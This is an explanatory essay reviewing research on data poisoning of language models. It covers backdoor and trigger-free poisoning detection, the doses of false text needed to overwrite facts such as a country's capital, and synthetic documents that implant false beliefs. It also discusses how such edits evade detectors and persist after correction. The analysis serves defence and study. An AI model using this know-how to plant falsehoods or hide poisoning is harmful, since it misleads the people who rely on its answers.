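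*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) shows the limits of backdoor detection in a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The defender in its tests can inspect the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. The best method added each of about 24,000 candidate tokens to a set of prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17, but the list of candidates always included it, which a defender could not guarantee.

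One attack in the benchmark comes closer to a planted false belief. Hughes and colleagues trained models to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up, with no added trigger. The models did so in 55% to 100% of relevant answers, depending on the model. They call it the stealthiest attack they tested, because a search over tokens can't find it and a defender has to suspect the right person already. The false founding date is hard to find for the same reasons, and a defender who suspects the village also needs to know the correct date.

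Hughes and colleagues found one unexpected warning sign in scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Some poisoned models scored up to ten points higher or lower than clean ones. But they had fine-tuned these models to behave differently across many prompts, using data in which up to a tenth of the examples were poisoned. One wrong date should have no visible effect on the score.

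*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) presents a method for detecting poisoning that doesn't rely on triggers. In these attacks, a model inserts the attacker's chosen word or sentence whenever it performs a certain task, such as writing verse. The method compares a fine-tuned model with the original on 141 tasks and selects the three on which their next-token probabilities differ most. It then searches for new words or phrases that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses to one of those tasks. In the main test, it identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned models, including 45 of the 53 in which the attack had worked well. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

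This method can't find the Berlin edit either. It needs an unpoisoned original model for comparison, but a claim planted in pretraining is already in the original, so the comparison would show no difference. It also looks for content that recurs across a whole task, but a false capital appears only when the subject is France.

A developer who controls pretraining can also measure the risk in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest planting harmless backdoors at different rates in large training runs and checking which survive to the end. A developer could do the same with false facts about invented villages, stating some once and others hundreds of times. The developer could then estimate directly how many copies of a false claim its own filters and post-training let through, though the test would not find an attacker's edits.

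## What makes a known fact easy or hard to overwrite

The models in the pretraining experiments were trained on the false claims while they were still learning the true ones. Taking a finished model that already answers correctly and training it on false text shows more directly what makes a known fact hard to overwrite.

Whether new text overwrites a known fact depends mainly on how much of the text is false, how well established the fact is, and how plausible the falsehood is.

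### The share of false text

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, varied the share of false text about settled facts, such as the capital of France. GPT-5 proposed a credible wrong answer for each fact, and the researchers checked it. The wrong answers included Marseille as the capital of France, the tiger instead of the cheetah as the fastest animal, and 78 instead of 79 as the atomic number of gold. The researchers put the true and false claims into short texts in the style of an encyclopedia, a news report, a forum, social media or an academic paper. They then continued pretraining four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 500 million to 7 billion parameters, on texts about 52 of the facts.

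These texts made up the whole corpus, so a false share of 10% means that one in ten statements about the tested facts was false. This share is f/(t + f), not a poisoning rate. If an ordinary corpus contains a million statements that Paris is the capital of France, an attacker needs about 111,000 false ones to reach a share of 10%. In the experiment, each fact appeared in roughly 900 texts, so about 90 false ones were enough to reach that share.

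| Share of false texts | Answers that gave the planted falsehood |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, up to about 64% |

Typically 25% to 35% of answers were unclear, matching neither the true nor the false version. With a tenth of the text false, the 3-billion-parameter model gave the true answer 64% of the time and the false one 8%. Leaving out the unclear answers, 11% were false, close to the share in the text. When half the text was false, between a third and a half of the clear answers were false. The models' answers thus roughly followed the proportions of the new text, but leaned somewhat towards what the models had learned before. According to the paper's abstract, "moderate" poisoning of 50% to 100% flips more than 55% of responses, but the detailed results show this only from 90% upwards.

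Some of the false answers at the lowest share may be ordinary mistakes. Even before the extra training, one model picked "hockey stick" as the rubber object that hockey players hit. Churina and colleagues trained a control model on true statements only, but they report its scores on general benchmarks, not on the 52 facts.

### Sudden flips

To follow a fact during training, Churina and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two answers in saved copies of each model:

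preference = log p(true answer | question) − log p(false answer | question).

A positive value means the model favours Paris, and a negative value means it favours Marseille. The paper reports that the favoured answers hardly changed for long stretches, then switched quickly to the false ones. When all the text was false, a visible shift came after about 1,000 training steps. The paper equates this with 100,000 tokens, but its settings, four texts of up to 256 tokens per step, give up to about a million. Divided among 52 facts, that is at most 20,000 tokens and fewer than 80 texts per fact.

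Churina and colleagues suggest that a false association stays hidden until the model has seen it often enough, and then takes over. The change may look more sudden than it is because it is measured by which answer the model favours. If the preference for the true answer falls steadily from 5 to −5, the favoured answer stays the same for the first half of the fall and then switches at once. A developer who checks only the answers would notice nothing during that first half, which is a good reason to follow the paper's recommendation and track the probabilities as well.

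Models switched to the false answer much earlier for some facts. After 100 steps, or about eight texts per fact, a 7-billion-parameter model answered that 5 times 6 is 25. A smaller model that had seen equal amounts of true and false text named the Lusitania, not the Titanic, as the ship that sank on its maiden voyage in 1912.

One model with 3 billion parameters gave Marseille as the capital of France although only a tenth of its new text was false. Its explanation described the city's port, neighbourhoods and food, but gave no reason why it should be the capital. Another, trained much longer on text that was nine-tenths false, also gave Marseille, then produced a request for tips on where to stay, like a post in a travel forum. These are single examples, and the paper does not report how often the models got this question wrong.

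The forum post is a sign of wider damage. The original 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.529 on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, and the poisoned versions averaged between 0.37 and 0.41. Most of this drop probably came from thousands of steps of training on nothing but quiz facts, although Churina and colleagues blame the false statements. The control model, trained only on true statements, also lost 0.15 to 0.17 points by the later stages. A developer updating a commercial model would mix in a great deal of other text, which could produce quite different results.

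Churina and colleagues also examined where in the model the change takes place. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and researchers can estimate which answer each layer favours. In the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 36 layers, the false answers overtook the right ones mostly in the last dozen layers, and only when at least half the text was false. They take this as a sign that the earlier layers still contain the right answer. But the middle layers favoured neither answer on average, so a change there would have been hard to see.

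Copying part of a clean model's internal state into the poisoned model also restored up to 56.8% of the true answers. This worked best in late layers, where the copied state already carries much of the clean model's answer, so the result is weak evidence that the poisoned model still stored the truth.

### Does fame protect a fact?

Churina and colleagues report that concrete, common facts were easier to overwrite than specialised or time-specific ones. This is surprising, since a model has seen the common facts far more often. Their evidence is a table that lists the most and least resistant questions only by number. Elsewhere the paper identifies question 2 as the one about the hockey puck, which was often among the least resistant, and question 7 as the one about the cheetah, which was nearly always among the most resistant. Both facts are concrete and well known, yet they fall at opposite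 ends of the table, so they do not support the pattern. The paper also has no count of how often each fact appears in training text.

The plausibility of the false answer may explain the hockey result better. The planted answer was "ball", and people do play street hockey with a ball. Several of the training texts were about street hockey, so they were close to true. The claim that a tiger outruns a cheetah has no similar basis in fact.

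Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, tested the effect of fame more directly. They paired ten widely covered subjects with ten rarely covered ones from the same fields, using Google searches and Wikipedia page views to tell them apart. Nvidia, for example, was paired with Lattice Semiconductor, a much smaller chip company. They collected Wikipedia articles and other public texts about each subject and changed one detail in the same way throughout. The detail was a date, a place or a name, so that Nvidia's founding year became 1990 instead of 1993. They then reworded the texts, turned them into questions and answers, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on up to 250 of them. The measure was

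rise in errors = error rate after fine-tuning − error rate before fine-tuning.

With 200 altered examples, errors rose by 34.9 percentage points for the well-known subjects and by 53.6 points for the obscure ones. Obscure subjects needed about 40% fewer examples for the same damage.

This appears to contradict *Layer of Truth*. Peng and colleagues' result deserves more weight because they chose subjects in advance that differed in fame but were otherwise similar. The two experiments also cover different ranges of fame. Nearly all the facts that *Layer of Truth* names are ones many people learn at school, so even a correct ranking of them would be little guide to facts about Lattice Semiconductor or a village.

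Peng and colleagues' measure counts every wrong answer, not only the planted one. They also did not train a matched control on the true details, and a model's knowledge of a small company may be so weak that any fine-tuning on the subject disturbs it. The experiment shows that obscure facts are easier to damage, but it is less clear how much easier they are to replace with a chosen falsehood.

Overwriting the fact about Nvidia also took only about 1.7 times as many false examples as overwriting the one about Lattice, although the web presumably mentions Nvidia thousands of times more often. If all those earlier statements counted fully in the formula f/(t + f), the gap would be much larger. It was probably this small because the model saw the true statements about Nvidia during pretraining and saw almost none of them again while it trained on the false ones. Fame seems to make a fact harder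 to overwrite mainly when true statements keep appearing alongside the false ones, as they would if someone planted the Berlin sentence in a pretraining corpus.

Peng and colleagues also mixed the altered examples with 49 or 99 times as much ordinary Wikipedia text. At 99 to 1, the rise in errors fell below 20 points for the well-known subjects and below 35 for the obscure ones, so the gap between the two groups remained. The extra text presumably contained very little about when Nvidia was founded, so it did little to counteract the false date.

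Repeating the same falsehood worked better than scattering errors. In the 99-to-1 mixture, 200 consistent alterations did 33% more damage to well-known subjects than 200 texts with errors in several random places, and 65% more to obscure ones. This fits Krestnikov's finding that models learn one consistent false rule more readily than a variety of mistakes.

### Why a famous fact might resist

According to Peng and colleagues, a model stores famous facts in several places, because it has trained on them so often, and links them to many related ideas. Damage to one copy or link then leaves others intact. As evidence, they found that models with fewer parameters were easier to poison. With 200 examples, errors in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters rose 37% more for well-known subjects, and 64% more for obscure ones, than in models about nine times as large. Models compressed by removing parameters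 were also more vulnerable. These results fit the explanation but do not prove it, because smaller models differ from larger ones in many ways besides how many copies of a fact they store.

Errors can also spread between linked famous subjects. When the altered texts raised errors about Nvidia by about 42 points, errors about AMD, a rival chipmaker that the texts had not targeted, rose by about 15. When the targets were obscure, errors about related subjects rose by less than 7.5 points. Altering texts about Nvidia and AMD together damaged the model's knowledge of Nvidia 26% more than altering texts about Nvidia alone. An attacker who wanted a model to name Berlin as the capital of France might therefore do better to also claim that the president's residence and the ministries are there, although that would mean changing many more closely watched articles.

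People also find false claims harder to spot when the subject is obscure. Peng and colleagues asked 200 people to tell real facts from altered ones, and the participants were right only 44% of the time. They did about 20% better on well-known subjects. The readers who might correct a Wikipedia article are therefore weaker on the same subjects as the models.

### Training on thousands of invented documents

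A false claim can also fail because it clashes with too much else the model has learned. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied this with 24 false claims of varying plausibility to find out whether AI safety researchers can reliably change what a model treats as true.

| Type of claim | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | None |
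| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Some reports say otherwise |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Apparent on a closer look |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science |

For each claim, Slocum and colleagues wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, with background and reasons. A language model used this description to draft and revise 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and research papers. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. This technique is called synthetic document finetuning. The false documents contained about 20 million tokens per claim and cost $16 to $80 to generate, depending on the model used.

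In tests with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, the models usually began to favour the false claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. Egregious claims needed more documents, and more varied ones. For one such claim, repeating 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones cut the share of false answers from 80% to 50%, with the same amount of training.

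### Testing more than the answer

Besides asking direct questions, Slocum and colleagues tested "belief depth", which covers the model's behavior on related tasks, its resistance to challenges, and its internal activity. One false claim they tested was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the normal temperature is about 350°F. They asked the model to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. A second language model judged whether each response fitted the true or the false temperature, and the researchers left out unclear cases.

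Models trained on the documents generally used the false claims in such tasks, unless the claims were egregious. Their answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean also matched the claims, although all the documents were in English. The much smaller models in *Layer of Truth* gave more unclear answers when questioned in Russian. The difference may be due to model size or to the amount and variety of the false text.

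To test the claims, Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked the models to find the errors in a text containing the false claim, and had another language model argue against it for four turns. The models stuck to most of the conceivable claims, and some even defended them with details from the invented documents. Giving a model more room to reason did not dislodge the claims either. In tests, Qwen3-32B switched from one version of the fact to the other while reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

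Claims that the researchers put only in the prompt were much weaker under this kind of pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* reports a similar gap. Even a model trained to accept facts listed in the prompt gave them up more easily in an argument than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single false fact.

Egregiously false claims were less stable. The model trained on the inverse cube law applied it to physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Physics questions alone would have suggested that the false law had replaced the true one.

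Slocum and colleagues looked for the same difference inside the models using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and sort statements into true and false. A probe trained on general knowledge classed most of the planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, again except for the egregious ones. The researchers then trained a stricter probe to separate planted falsehoods from true statements. It picked out most of the falsehoods but missed every claim about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five claims about earlier events. Its successes don't quite show that the model treats those claims as false, because the invented documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have responded partly to that.

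### Why conceivable falsehoods hold better

The probability that the original model assigned to the false answer before training was a good predictor of the result. Slocum and colleagues measured this probability with multiple-choice questions. Across the 24 claims, it explained about 60% of the variation in most of their tests. The model's ratings of how plausible the claims were predicted the result less well.

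The other facts a model has learned probably explain much of this. Little else depends on whether a golfer turned down a contract, so a model can train on the false version without running into many contradictions. The inverse square law of gravity is tied to orbits, tides, satellites and many textbook exercises. The invented documents change the model's answer to a direct question about gravity, but they can't cover all of these related facts, and when the model is asked for criticism, it draws on the ones that haven't changed.

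This does not conflict with the "Outlandish" experiments, in which absurd claims lasted longer than sensible ones. Those experiments tested whether a model could still complete a strange sentence, which it may do without applying the claim elsewhere.

The results for recent events should be read with some caution, because the original model already leaned towards many of the false versions. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and a claim that such an event never happened can seem more likely than the truth. A high score for such a claim therefore partly reflects the choice of events.

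Whether the documents looked trustworthy made little difference. The models learned the claims about equally well when the people and institutions in the documents were real and respected, invented, or left out. Replacing technical terms with simpler language weakened the effect somewhat. Li and colleagues had found a modest preference for newspaper-style text when two sources disagreed, but here all the documents made the same claim.

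Warnings had little effect. Slocum and colleagues put a line at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. This made the training less effective only for the egregious claims. Training still changed the model's answers about the more plausible claims, even though the model could easily recognise, when asked, that such documents were untrustworthy. A "citation needed" tag beside a false date on Wikipedia would probably protect a model even less.

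### Where the capital of France belongs

Slocum and colleagues mention changing France's capital from Paris to Rome only as an example of the simple edits made by techniques that alter a model's parameters directly. They did not train a model on a false capital. By their definitions, though, the claim that Berlin is the capital of France would be egregious, because it contradicts basic knowledge.

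With enough false documents, a model might well answer "Berlin" when asked directly. It would be less likely to tell a tourist to go to Berlin to see the French parliament, or to keep answering "Berlin" when a user objects. The edit "The capital of France is Berlin" also lacks the kind of supporting story that Slocum and colleagues supplied for each claim, since it doesn't explain how the capital came to be in another country.

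A claim that the French government moved to Lyon last month would be easier to plant, because it describes an event after the model's earlier training ended and so doesn't contradict older statements about Paris. A false founding date for a village would be easier still, because little in the model's earlier training favors, say, 1340 over 1390.

Model size may matter less for such claims than Peng and colleagues' results suggest. Slocum and colleagues planted six claims in models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models adopted them at least as strongly as smaller ones. Peng and colleagues used at most 250 examples, while Slocum and colleagues used tens of thousands of documents. A larger model may resist a small amount of false text but learn a large amount more thoroughly. Neither team trained the models on clean text afterwards, so their results do not show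 how long the claims would last.

### Real edits that are true

An edit that contradicts nothing avoids most of these obstacles, and Wikipedia's editors have less reason to remove it if it is true. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) studies 125 real edits by Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a volunteer group that adds sourced passages on animal welfare to articles about companies, politicians and other subjects. One passage describes a restaurant chain's promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens.

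The researchers first compared 36 passages that volunteers had added to articles with other sections of the same articles. For each one, they calculated how training on it would adjust Llama 3.1 and how closely this matched the adjustment for answering a given question. The volunteers' passages made up 68% of the five best matches for questions about animal welfare. For other questions about the same companies and people, they made up about half, as expected by chance.

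They also fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 118 of the edited texts and another on 118 unrelated Wikipedia texts. The model trained on the edits predicted animal welfare text better, with 32% lower perplexity. The ten most influential documents for welfare questions were all edits by the group, according to a separate estimate of what would change if each document were missing from the training data.

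These results show that a model learns from what volunteers add to Wikipedia, but they don't show that it learns anything false. A comment on a summary of the study, *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia*, argues that the edits are factual and make the articles more balanced. The volunteers influence the model by choosing which true things to add. If an article about a restaurant chain has a section on caged hens, the model is trained on more text linking the two and may mention hens more readily.

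The evidence for even this effect is limited. Almost any model gets better at predicting text on a subject after training on similar text, and the control texts were not about animal welfare. A fairer comparison would use welfare passages by other writers. The edits made up half or all of the text in the fine-tuning experiments, but they would be a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus. Brazilek and colleagues measured how well models predict text and did not test what a chatbot tells its users. Gnauck, one of the three researchers, belongs to the group whose edits they studied.

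## The experiment that taught models a false capital of France

Tian and Rizoiu trained language models on the example sentence, "The capital of France is Berlin", and on similar sentences about other countries. Churina and colleagues had already got a model to name Marseille as the French capital, but they did not test decisions that depend on the fact. Tian and Rizoiu tested such decisions and found that models that gave the false capital almost every time seldom acted on it, and that some models that had relearned the right answer still made wrong decisions.

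### The training text

The experiment used continued pretraining, so the models had already seen the right capitals many times. For the two smallest models, with 500 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the training text contained 465 true sentences about the capital of each of 43 countries, or 19,995 in all. For each of 11 of these countries, Tian and Rizoiu added as many as 1,000 sentences naming a wrong capital and left the true ones in place. They call the number added per country the dose. Each sentence followed one of five patterns and was 8 to 20 tokens long. The models trained on the whole set three times.

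Each poisoned model had a matched control. The two smallest models also had a second control, which differed from the first only in its random seed. Comparing the two controls shows how often models trained without poisoned data disagree on a question by chance.

False sentences made up about 21% of the tokens at a dose of 500 and 35% at a dose of 1,000. No Wikipedia edit could make up nearly that much of a pretraining corpus. A thousand such sentences contain at most 20,000 tokens, and their share is high only because the rest of the text consists entirely of true sentences about capitals. The experiment therefore shows what happens when false statements about a capital are about as common as true ones in the text a model is training on, but not how an attacker could bring that about for France.

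The main comparison covered eight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Kimi families, with five runs each at a dose of 1,000. Most are small by current standards. The largest has 48 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time, and the others have at most 9 billion.

### How many false sentences it took

Tian and Rizoiu used a direct probe, a test of the altered fact itself. They gave each model the opening of a sentence about a country's capital and compared how well the two cities fitted as the next words:

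preference for the false capital = exp(L_false) / (exp(L_true) + exp(L_false)),

where L is the average log probability of the tokens in the city's name. The model fails the probe if the preference is above one half.

With 500 false sentences against 465 true ones, each of the two smallest models preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases (11 countries in three runs). With 1,000 false sentences, both preferred the false capital every time, and across all eight models the false capital was preferred in 95.8% to 100% of probes.

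Tian and Rizoiu don't compare these results with the ideal probability f/(t + f), but it can be calculated from their numbers. At a dose of 500, the formula gives 500/965, or 52%. The two capitals are then almost tied, so small differences between countries decide the winner, and a split of 15 to 18 is about what one would expect. At a dose of 1,000, the formula gives 68%, enough for the false capital to win in nearly every country.

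The average preferences from a separate series of runs also follow the formula fairly well.

| Model size (parameters) | False sentences per country | Ideal probability, f/(t + f) | Average preference for the false capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 100 | 18% | 17% |
| 500 million | 1,000 | 68% | 61% |
| 1.5 billion | 500 | 52% | 43% |
| 1.5 billion | 1,000 | 68% | 57% |

The measured values match the formula only roughly, because the probe averages over the tokens in a name and considers only two cities. All four values are a little below the formula's predictions, and the larger model's are further below, perhaps because some effect of the original pretraining remained.

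That effect was small. The models had already seen a lot of text about Paris before the 465 true sentences. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) searched a training corpus for the countries and capitals in its test set and found about 128,500 occurrences per name on average. Most of these don't state which city is the capital, but suppose that one in a hundred does, and that each counts as much as a new sentence. Then t rises from 465 to about 1,750, and a dose of 1,000 gives "Berlin" only 36%. Paris should therefore win, but it lost almost every time. As in the experiment with Nvidia's founding date, true statements offered little protection once the model stopped training on them.

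Far fewer false sentences were enough when the training text contained no true ones. In separate runs, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B were trained on each of 12 false capitals 128 times, alongside background text that didn't mention the target countries, and both then preferred all 12 false capitals. The ratio can explain this result, since t was zero, but the learning rate was also at least four times higher than for the two smallest models, so 128 can't be compared directly with 500.

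In another run, 999 false sentences spread across the target countries raised the probability of the false capital's first token to about 13%. The models still wrote no false capital in 55 answers, as one would expect of models that pick the most likely token.

The wording of the question also mattered. After the 128 repetitions, Llama gave 6 of the 12 false capitals when asked for a city and 11 when asked for a full sentence. A Qwen model taught the same 12 false capitals did the opposite, giving 11 of them when asked for a city but the correct capital in all 12 full sentences. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) reports similarly mixed results from a test that changed facts, such as making Paris the capital of Germany. For 29% of the facts that a small Qwen model had memorised beforehand, it afterwards gave only the false answer. It gave only the true answer for 12% and both answers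 for 37%.

### A card game that depends on the capital

To turn a model's answers into a decision, Tian and Rizoiu built a game called Guess the Capital. Each board has eight city cards, showing the true capital, the false one and six other cities. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is one of four named cities. A fixed rule with no knowledge of geography then tries to pick the right card by choosing the one that agrees with the most answers. The model is never shown the whole board, and its training text contained nothing about the game. Because the rule never changes, two models that lead to different picks on the same board must have given different answers.

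Here is an invented board that follows the rules. The country is France, and the cards are Paris, Berlin, Rome, Madrid, Tokyo, Ottawa, Lima and Cairo.

| Question | Is the capital one of these? | Answer for Paris | Answer for Berlin | A mixed set of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paris, Rome, Tokyo, Lima | yes | no | no |
| 2 | Berlin, Rome, Ottawa, Lima | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | Paris, Berlin, Tokyo, Ottawa | yes | yes | yes |
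| 4 | Madrid, Tokyo, Ottawa, Lima | no | no | no |
| 5 | Paris, Rome, Madrid, Ottawa | yes | no | yes |
| 6 | Berlin, Rome, Madrid, Tokyo | no | yes | no |
| 7 | Paris, Berlin, Madrid, Lima | yes | yes | no |

No group includes Cairo, so answering no to all seven questions selects it. The correct answers for any two cities differ on exactly four questions, which for Paris and Berlin are questions 1, 2, 5 and 6. A single wrong answer can't change the pick, because the remaining answers still fit the correct city best. Berlin wins if the model answers at least three of those four questions as if Berlin were the capital. If it answers only two that way, Paris and Berlin tie, and the rule then uses how strongly the model leaned towards each answer.

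The last column shows how the rule can pick a third city. The model answers questions 1 and 2 as if the capital were Berlin, answers 5 and 6 as if it were Paris, and gets question 7 wrong. Three answers conflict with Paris and three with Berlin, but only the answer to question 4 conflicts with Ottawa. The rule therefore picks Ottawa, although no training sentence identified Ottawa as the capital of France.

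Instead of having the model write out its answers, Tian and Rizoiu measured how strongly it leaned towards "true" over "false" on each question, for the four named cities and for the other four. They counted a yes if it leaned more towards "true" for the named group. Comparing the two groups cancels out any general preference for the word "true".

Each country had 25 boards. The table gives the results at a dose of 1,000, in per cent.

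| Model | False capital preferred in direct probe | False card picked, control | False card picked, poisoned | Right card picked, control | Right card picked, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 100.0 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 100.0 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 88.7 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 97.2 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 91.4 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 96.4 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 84.7 | 79.2 |
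| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 98.6 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 99.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 99.4 | 96.1 |
| Kimi Linear, 48 billion | 95.8 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 84.2 | 78.9 |

False picks rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points over the controls. Even at a dose of 4,000, none of the six models tested picked the false card on more than 19.6% of boards. At that dose, about 90% of the statements about a target's capital should be false if the number of true ones stayed at 465.

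The rule's tolerance for errors explains part of this, since one or two answers in favour of Berlin often don't change the result. But the gap also appears in individual answers. The smallest poisoned model had preferred the false capital every time in the direct probe, but on questions that put the true and false capitals in different groups, it favoured the false capital's side 42% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for the controls.

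Poor play also explains only part of the result. The smallest control picked the right card on just 56.5% of boards, so that model is bad at the game regardless of what it has learned. Qwen3.5's control, however, was right on 99.4% of boards. After the false training, Qwen3.5 preferred the false capital in 99.6% of direct probes but still led the rule to the right card on 96.1% of boards. Training seems to have changed how the model completes a sentence about a capital, but left most of what it uses to judge a list of cities unchanged.

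Accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, and in most of the models it fell by more than false picks rose. Some of the other errors probably arise as in the Ottawa example. In the smallest model, accuracy fell only on questions that separate the true and false capitals, from 69% to 55%, and rose slightly on the rest. In Gemma's runs with 128 repetitions, however, accuracy fell by 13 points on the separating questions and by 19 on the others. This looks more like general damage to the model's ability to answer such questions than a change of capital.

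Very little of this shows up on a standard exam. Tian and Rizoiu taught Qwen3.5 that Beijing is the capital of Spain and tested it on MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Its score dropped from 77.4% to 73.0%, but the control's score also dropped, to 73.3%, so nearly all the loss came from the extra training rather than the falsehood. In a parallel test, false text about which side of the body the spleen is on reversed the model's answers to all 12 targeted questions, but the model still correctly answered both MMLU questions about the spleen's location.

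### Why the answer and the decision come apart

A model can also answer the direct probe correctly and still change its decision. At a dose of 500, the smallest model switched from the right card to the false one on 63 boards, and for 26 of these it still preferred the country's true capital in the probe. The 1.5-billion-parameter model switched on 18 boards and still preferred the true capital for 12 of them. The two controls differed from each other in this way on only about 3 boards for the smallest model and 1.5 for the larger one.

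This can happen because the two capitals are nearly tied. In the smallest control, the true capital led by more than 16 units of log probability per token, a factor of several million. In the poisoned model's passing cases, the lead was 0.15, a factor of about 1.2. The probe records a pass in both cases, which is another reason for developers to track the probabilities as well as the answers.

Models may also store a fact separately for different kinds of question. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed individual facts through the training of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. They checked when the model could first use each fact to complete a sentence, answer an open question, pick from a list, or judge a statement true or false. In 47.9% of the cases they tested, a fact that worked for one task did not soon work for another task the model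 could already do, as would be expected if both tasks drew on the same stored fact. In other models, they found small groups of components that, when switched off, impaired a fact in one kind of question but left it largely intact in the others.

This would explain why a model that completes a sentence with "Berlin" can still judge a group containing Paris correctly. The fit is imperfect, because Elhelo and colleagues also found that facts learned in tasks where the model produces the answer generally carried over to other tasks. But those facts came from years' worth of varied text, while the false capitals came from five sentence patterns.

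The narrow wording probably matters a lot. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) found that models taught a fact through one repeated statement could often state it but not use it, and that more training of the same kind did not consistently help them use it. Training on 24 differently worded questions about the fact closed most of the gap between stating and using it, even though none of the questions showed the fact in use. Slocum and colleagues found that models trained on thousands of varied documents applied most false claims in practical tasks. An attacker who stated the false capital in many different ways might therefore affect more decisions than Tian and Rizoiu's sentences did. But a false capital is the kind of egregious claim that held up worst in Slocum and colleagues' tests, and nobody has tried the card game on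 a model trained with such documents.

A false capital is much more likely to affect a model's answer if the model writes it down first. Tian and Rizoiu asked a Qwen model, poisoned with text that named London as the capital of France, which currency is used in the capital of France. It answered the euro when asked for the currency alone, but London and then pound sterling when asked to name the capital first. Only four prompts passed all their checks on whether the model knew the necessary facts, and all four produced this pattern. In a wider set of 231 questions without those checks, poisoned models gave the false city's currency, continent or language 63 times when they named the capital first, and once when they did not. The short answer doesn't prove that the model was using Paris, since it can recall France's currency without recalling the capital. Still, the result suggests that the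 card game may understate the risk for assistants that reason in writing before they act.

### Training the truth back in

The easiest response for a developer who discovers the false sentences after training is to leave them out of further training and wait for the claim to fade. Tian and Rizoiu tried this with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using 2,048 more training steps on geography statements that didn't mention the target countries. The models began their answers with the false capital on 121 of 165 prompts before these steps and on 146 afterwards.

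Earlier single runs with other models gave less extreme results, but the false answers survived in those too. This seems to conflict with the results of Graf and colleagues, whose larger models lost most of a planted brand preference during fine-tuning. But the extra training here was short and narrow. It used 120 statements and about two million tokens, nearly 50,000 times fewer than Olmo 3's midtraining. The experiment shows that a false capital doesn't fade quickly when nothing contradicts it, but not how long it would last in a commercial model.

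The other response is to train the model on the right capitals. Tian and Rizoiu tested this in two studies, only one of which had left the true sentences in the training text alongside the false ones.

In the replacement study, false sentences replaced all the true ones about 11 countries, and each country's false capital was the true capital of another country. After 2,048 steps of repair training on true sentences, the models preferred the right capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons. But the rule, using these models, picked the right card on only 10.8% of boards, slightly worse than the 12.5% expected from picking at random. With the control models, after the same extra training, it picked the right card on 88.4% of boards.

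The poison alone hadn't done this. Before the correction, the poisoned models had been right on 81% to 94% of boards, so the ability to play collapsed while they were relearning the truth. To separate the effect of the true sentences from that of simply training for longer, Tian and Rizoiu calculated

extra cost of correction = (P_corrected − P_replay) − (C_corrected − C_replay),

where P and C are the game accuracies of the poisoned and clean models, and "replay" means the same amount of further training without the target countries. The result was −67, −27 and −72 percentage points in the three runs.

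The models' answers had become close to random. They answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions for which that was right and to 49.0% of those for which it was wrong. The rule picked the false capitals on only 25 of 825 boards, so the models had not gone back to them. Even on questions that put the true and false capitals in the same group, where the answer is the same whichever city is the capital, their accuracy was 39%, compared with 86% for the corrected controls.

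Tian and Rizoiu don't identify the cause, but work by O'Neill and colleagues suggests one possibility. They taught a model 20 invented facts one after another, then asked it about the first 19. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when each lesson repeated a single statement in two formats, and 46% when the lessons used varied examples. Its recall of an earlier fact depended on how they taught the later ones, and how they had taught the earlier fact made no clear difference. Correcting 11 capitals with a few repeated sentence patterns may damage other abilities in the same way. The controls already knew the right capitals, so the correction would have changed little in them. If this is right, a developer should correct a model with varied text, but Tian and Rizoiu did not test that.

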